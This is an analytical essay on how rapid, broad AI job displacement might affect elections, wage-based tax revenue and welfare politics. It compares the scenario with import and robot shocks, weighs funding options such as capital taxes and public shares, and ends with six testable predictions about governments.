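Germany's unemployment fund was funded from wages, so its income fell in the Depression just as more people needed it. If AI displaced workers quickly and in most occupations at once, a modern government's whole budget could face a similar problem. No rich country has experienced displacement like that, so evidence on the effects of imports and robots is hard to apply.

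### How soon could it happen?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

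Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% in the group's own model, even on its most bullish member's settings. An earlier forecast from the group had been too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

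The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel that answered in April and May. The panel forecast when a commercial AI system would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, expected it in 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

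The panel answered before METR published its estimate. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel might well give earlier dates today.

We can't infer from these dates when people would lose their jobs, because firms take time to reorganize, check the AI's work and settle who is liable for its mistakes. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of rapid AI adoption, Chen (2026) assumes that AI could eventually do about 60% of tasks and that firms would automate 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. Governments can also delay adoption. China has slowed the spread of driverless cars partly to protect millions of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, according to The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*. AI that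 can do most office work could therefore arrive in 2027 and still take ten years to displace most of the people who do it.

### How AI would differ from imports and robots

Suppose AI displaces 5% of American workers in two years. The labor force is about 170 million, so that would be about 8.5 million people. This scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. The table compares it with the two shocks researchers have studied most.

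| | Chinese imports | Industrial robots | Fast, broad AI displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 200,000 American jobs a year | Gradual, over two decades or more | More than 4 million workers a year |
| Workers affected | 2.4 million by 2011 | Fewer than imports | 8.5 million |
| Places | Textile and furniture towns, many in the South | Car-making areas | Almost everywhere, with the highest exposure in big cities |
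| Education | Mostly people without degrees | Mostly people without degrees | Many graduates |
| Visibility of the cause | High, since foreign goods are easy to recognize | Low, since few voters blame robots | High for layoffs at well-known firms, low for jobs that nobody advertises |
| Who gains | Shoppers and firms that buy imported parts | Firms that automate and their skilled workers | Owners of AI firms, chips and data centers, workers whom AI assists, and shoppers |

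The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and that workers in around half of those could lose work or earn less. According to The Ideas Letter, law firms and consultancies already report using AI for document review and basic analysis, work their junior staff used to do. Such firms can eliminate entry-level jobs while keeping all their senior staff.

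Carvalho points out that when earlier machines took over manual tasks, people moved up to work that required thinking. If AI takes over the thinking, there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". In Jackson and Kanik's formal model, displaced workers find other work, but their wages fall. Unemployment figures would not capture the loss to a translator who is displaced by AI and goes straight into a job as a hotel receptionist on two thirds of the pay.

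Manual workers could do better than office workers for a while. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, because robots are scarcer than software. An electrician in a former furniture town might then gain on an accountant in Manhattan, reversing the pattern of the past thirty years.

### Why the old estimates cannot be multiplied

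Scaling up the results for imports gives little indication of how displacement by AI would affect voting. Competition from China moved the presidential vote about one point toward the Republicans in more exposed counties. The AI scenario involves about 3.5 times as many workers and happens about twenty times as fast, so the estimated shift would be 3.5 points if scaled by the number of workers and 20 points if scaled by speed.

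One problem is that the old estimates compare places, so they miss any effect that is the same everywhere. Suppose that AI displaces 6% of workers in one county and 4% in another, that each percentage point of displacement lowers the governing party's vote share by one point, and that alarming news lowers it by another 5 points in every county. The party then loses 11 points in the first county and 9 in the second. A researcher comparing the two would find a 2-point gap and correctly conclude that each point of displacement lowers the vote share by one point. But applying that estimate to a national displacement of 5% predicts a loss of 5 points, when the true loss is 10.

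The error can also go the other way. If cheap AI services won the party 3 points everywhere and there was no general alarm, it would lose 3 points in one county and 1 in the other. The gap would still be 2 points, but the party would lose only 2 points nationally. This problem matters more for AI than it did for imports, because exposure to AI varies much less from state to state. Comparisons between places could therefore miss most of AI's political effect.

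Past shocks were also small enough for the rest of the economy to absorb. When furniture factories closed, taxpayers elsewhere paid for the extra Medicare and disability benefits, and most young people in the affected towns could still look for work in other industries. In a broad shock, fewer places would be doing well enough to help. Doubling the number of displaced workers could therefore more than double the harm.

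Chen describes one way displacement could become fast and broad. Each firm saves money by replacing staff, but the replaced workers spend less, so other firms' profits shrink and those firms replace staff too. In Chen's model, new kinds of work can absorb the displaced people, labor's share of income can settle at a lower level, or the process can feed on itself until wages almost disappear. Which of these happens depends on how fast AI improves, firms adopt it and new work appears.

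The risk is greater if highly paid workers lose their jobs. The top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47% to 65% of consumer spending and are the most exposed to AI. Many have mortgages that lenders approved on the assumption of a steady professional salary, and American home loans total about $13 trillion. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. Government transfers or lower interest rates could support consumer spending, and companies' investment in data centers also adds to total spending.

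We also can't predict from past votes which party workers displaced by AI would support. Import competition alone helped first one party and then the other, and we have no comparable evidence on how millions of displaced lawyers, programmers and office managers would vote.

Parties might have less time to respond to fast AI displacement than they had with the trade shock. Republican gains in House seats from that shock took about a decade to appear, a period that included several elections. If 5% of workers were displaced in two years, the United States would hold at most one national election in that time. If two in five of those workers were still looking for a job at the end of the two years, unemployment would have risen by two percentage points, the threshold in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

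### Taxes that depend on wages

Carvalho expects that income tax revenue, one of governments' main sources of money, would fall sharply while demand for welfare payments jumped. How bad this gets depends on whether output grows faster than workers' share of it falls.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. Many countries tax capital more lightly than wages, so this example assumes a tax rate of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income. AI then cuts wages' share of output from 60% to 30%.

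| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24.0 |
| Labor share falls, no growth | 100 | 30 | 70 | 19.5 |
| Labor share falls, output up 23% | 123 | 37 | 86 | 24.0 |
| Labor share falls, output up 50% | 150 | 45 | 105 | 29.3 |

Without growth, the government loses almost a fifth of its revenue. Output has to rise by 23% to bring revenue back to where it was, which would take a little over four years at 5% annual growth, or more than ten years at 2%. If the labor share falls over two years, the government has to borrow, cut spending or raise taxes until revenue recovers.

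Even in the richest case, where output grows by 50%, the old tax system doesn't raise enough new revenue to replace workers' lost income. Their take-home pay drops from 42 to 31.5, a loss of 10.5, while tax revenue rises by only about 5.3, or about half the loss. Because capital income has grown from 40 to 105, raising the tax on capital from 15% to 20% would cover the rest.

The example assumes that capital income stays where the government can tax it. Carvalho describes how an AI company could register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its own local branches for using it, leaving little profit in high-tax countries. Countries that import AI would suffer most. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that a country whose machines belong to foreigners might look more equal because it has few rich owners, yet be poorer.

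Carvalho also imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. Today the family's business pays taxes on profits, wages and sales. After the conversion it would sell nothing and employ nobody, so it would owe none of them. This is an extreme case, and a tax on the factory's value would still apply.

### What governments could tax or own instead

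The most common proposal is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. No country has adopted one permanently. The payment has to rise with the economy, because at 5% growth a fixed payment would lose half its value relative to average income in about 14 years. Its effect on inequality also depends on who pays for it, since a basic income that workers funded from shrinking wages would do little for them.

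*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares ways to fund redistribution, using a model in which machines need instructions from either a person or an AI. As long as some essential tasks still require people, those people become scarce and well paid, and labor keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every task, nobody has to hire people. Software can be copied almost for free, but chips and robots remain scarce, so their owners end up with almost all the income.

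The tax that sounds most natural is a charge on each use of AI, often called a token tax after the small chunks of text that AI models process. It could raise useful sums at first, but software's share of national income would shrink toward zero as software became abundant, so the tax would raise less and less relative to the economy.

| Proposal | What it needs | If AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
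| Tax on AI use | Meters on a few large providers | Raises little |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Cooperation between countries, so that owners cannot move or hide it | Works |
| Permits to build chips and robots, sold at auction | A cap that countries agree on, and close inspection | Works |
| Tax on land or energy | Records of land values and electricity use | Works less reliably |
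| Tax on consumption | Higher rates for big spenders, or the poor pay most | Weakens if machines use much of the output themselves |
| Public shares in companies | A law that transfers part of the ownership | Works |

Land cannot move abroad and electricity is already metered, so taxes on them would be fairly easy to collect. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so taxing them could not soon replace taxes on wages. Permits are harder to evade than a tax on profits because a company has to buy them before it builds anything. Larsen and colleagues, who proposed the scheme, would pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend".

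Public ownership, often called universal basic capital, would give everyone a stake in companies and a share of their profits. People could not sell their stakes. Otherwise, poorer people would soon have to sell theirs, and the rich would end up with all the shares again. One version would require large firms to hand part of their stock to a public fund. It would base each firm's contribution on its sales within the country, to keep firms from leaving.

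An annual tax on capital gives owners a reason to lobby against it every year and to hide what they own, while public shares require one very large fight over who gives up the stock. After that, payments grow with profits without legislators having to vote on them each time. Shares also act as insurance, because they pay well if AI replaces labor and cost little if it does not. Stock ownership in the United States is so concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9 (1 would mean that one person owned everything), that most voters would gain from either approach. That may not be enough to pass one, since most voters would also gain from a wealth tax and its American supporters have been losing.

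Boix objects that a basic income could provoke a backlash among people with secure jobs, since successful welfare states rest on shared risk rather than pure redistribution. A fast, broad shock might weaken this objection, because a hospital manager who expects to lose their job next has a reason to support a basic income as insurance. Boix prefers to give each person some capital at birth, funded by a tax on robots, and let them spend only the returns. He would wait to do this until AI had created a permanently unemployed class, but by then the owners of AI might be much better able to refuse the tax.

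### If governments no longer need their citizens

Distributive conflict might also end because ordinary people lost the power to take part in it. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, argues that powerful organizations look after people because people make money for them, as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten their hold on power. A state that builds schools, for example, gets better-paid taxpayers. If AI did the work instead, the government would have no financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

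The argument rests on an analogy with oil. Governments funded by oil or minerals can often neglect their people because they do not depend on them for revenue. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. The essays suggest watching for when rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of oil states. They predict that AI will have a stronger effect than oil because it does not run out and can also replace soldiers and officials.

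Carvalho adds that people would lose strikes and riots as leverage. European elites shared wealth and votes in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Automated factories would keep running, and AI may also make protest harder. Local governments in China have responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and these purchases reduced it. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely, while the essays treat neglect as the default.

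This would be depoliticization by exclusion. Parties might stop arguing about benefits because the people who needed them could no longer make anyone listen.

Oil states do not all fit the argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Oman built public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Norway also spread its oil wealth widely, and The Intelligence Curse cites research which found that countries with strong democracies before they discovered oil did not become less democratic afterward. According to the essays, good institutions can break the pattern, but few countries are as well governed as Norway was. The essays also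 argue that Oman's rulers shared the money because they feared revolt, and that AI surveillance could remove that fear.

Boix is more hopeful. When a shock hurts voters, politicians who fear losing office respond with new programs or limits on the technology, which keeps people loyal to democracy. Like the political scientists Przeworski and Limongi, Boix finds that rich democracies survive. None of the 69 democratic collapses between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income per person above $10,000. But all of those rich countries still needed their workers. Boix says elections can correct course only if the shock is not too abrupt or large and if wealthy donors have not captured the politicians. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012.

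Pensioners are a better counterexample. They rarely strike and pay little tax on wages, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, and cutting their benefits is notoriously dangerous for politicians. Their votes are enough to protect those benefits, though it may help that most pensioners have children who work and that today's workers expect to retire. A country where almost nobody worked would test whether votes still protect people who have no economic leverage.

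In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, labor keeps its value as long as some essential tasks need people, so workers would lose their leverage only near the end of automation. Until then, people in the remaining essential jobs could have unusual leverage, although it is not clear that they would use it to help everyone else.

### Reasons to expect calmer politics

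A shock that hit professionals might produce a faster and more orderly response than one that hit factory towns, because lawyers, journalists and managers vote, know how to lobby and live near the people who make decisions. Some early evidence for this is that members of parliament have said far more about protecting copyright from AI than about compensation. But this also suggests that well-placed losers may win protection for their own professions and leave everyone else to cope on their own.

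The gains from AI could be easier to see than those from trade. People noticed closed factories far more than cheaper toys, but a free tutor or a quick medical answer is harder to miss. In the 2024 election, American counties where AI created jobs moved toward the party in power. But only 42% of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

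People who lose work to AI might also direct their blame more usefully. Workers who lost out to robots often turned against immigrants or trade, and taxing a foreign factory is difficult. A handful of AI companies are famous, profitable and based mostly in the United States, so anger at them could lead to taxes or public ownership, provided people know why they are out of work. Chen expects frozen hiring to appear before mass layoffs and to be the hardest change to detect. A graduate who hears nothing back from 200 applications has no particular company to blame, and might blame immigrants, the government or other graduates instead.

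AI could help governments deliver aid. Past programs reached few people partly because applicants had to prove why they had lost their jobs and officials had to check each case by hand. An AI system could find eligible people in payroll records, fill in their forms and answer questions at any hour. This is promising but unproven, and the Dutch child-benefit scandal shows how badly such systems can fail.

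Governments can also slow the change down. An essay in The Ideas Letter draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that societies protect themselves when markets disrupt people's lives, either through reforms such as the welfare state or by turning to fascists and communists. The essay finds that the United States funds chips and research but has done little to cushion workers. The European Union spent 19.2% of its output on social protection in 2023 but has few leading AI firms to tax. China speeds up automation where workers are scarce and delays it where it would put many people out of work, but without their consent. A slower pace gives tax systems and political parties time to adjust, though a country that slows down alone risks losing investment to rivals.

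Political calm is therefore most likely where the change is gradual and the people who lose out know what happened to them. It also depends on whether financial support reaches them before they lose faith in the government. If the AI Futures Project's timeline is right, few countries will have much time to arrange that support.

### What to expect from governments

These predictions apply if AI displaces several percent of a country's workers within a few years. They concern governance capacity, which can change faster than party systems.

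1. Governments that keep relying on wage taxes will see their revenue shrink as a share of output, even if the economy grows. American towns hit by Chinese imports lost revenue just as demand for their services rose, and the arithmetic is the same for a country, although a country can borrow. If the labor share fell by five points and revenue kept pace with output without any new taxes, this prediction would be wrong.

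2. Countries that buy their AI from abroad will run short of money sooner than the United States or China. This rests on theory and on the way that technology companies already shift profits between countries. An importing country that taxed foreign AI firms' local sales successfully for several years would count against it.

3. Legislatures will pass temporary help, mostly with borrowed money, well before they pass lasting taxes on capital or take public stakes in AI companies. The most generous version of American trade adjustment aid came during a recession, and Congress later let the program lapse. A permanent tax on capital or a public ownership law that passed while unemployment was still below 6% would be strong evidence against this.

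4. Aid will reach people through programs that already exist, and special programs for victims of AI will reach few. Trade adjustment aid supplied almost none of the extra benefits that went to places hit by imports, and the cause of a job loss will be even harder to prove when the job was never advertised. The prediction fails if a new AI program reaches most of the people it was designed for within a year.

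5. Governments that cut benefits to balance their budgets will lose trust, and votes, to populists faster than those that borrow. The evidence comes from Britain after 2010 and Germany in the early 1930s. Populists gaining just as quickly in countries that protected benefits would count against it, and the finding that generous welfare states did not stop workers exposed to automation from turning to the radical right already points that way.

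6. Countries that come to depend on AI companies for revenue will keep funding schools and health care if they had fair elections and an honest civil service beforehand, and will neglect them if they did not. This is the lesson of Norway and Equatorial Guinea, while Oman is a partial exception. An established democracy that cut spending on schools while its revenue from AI was rising would be the clearest sign that votes are not enough.
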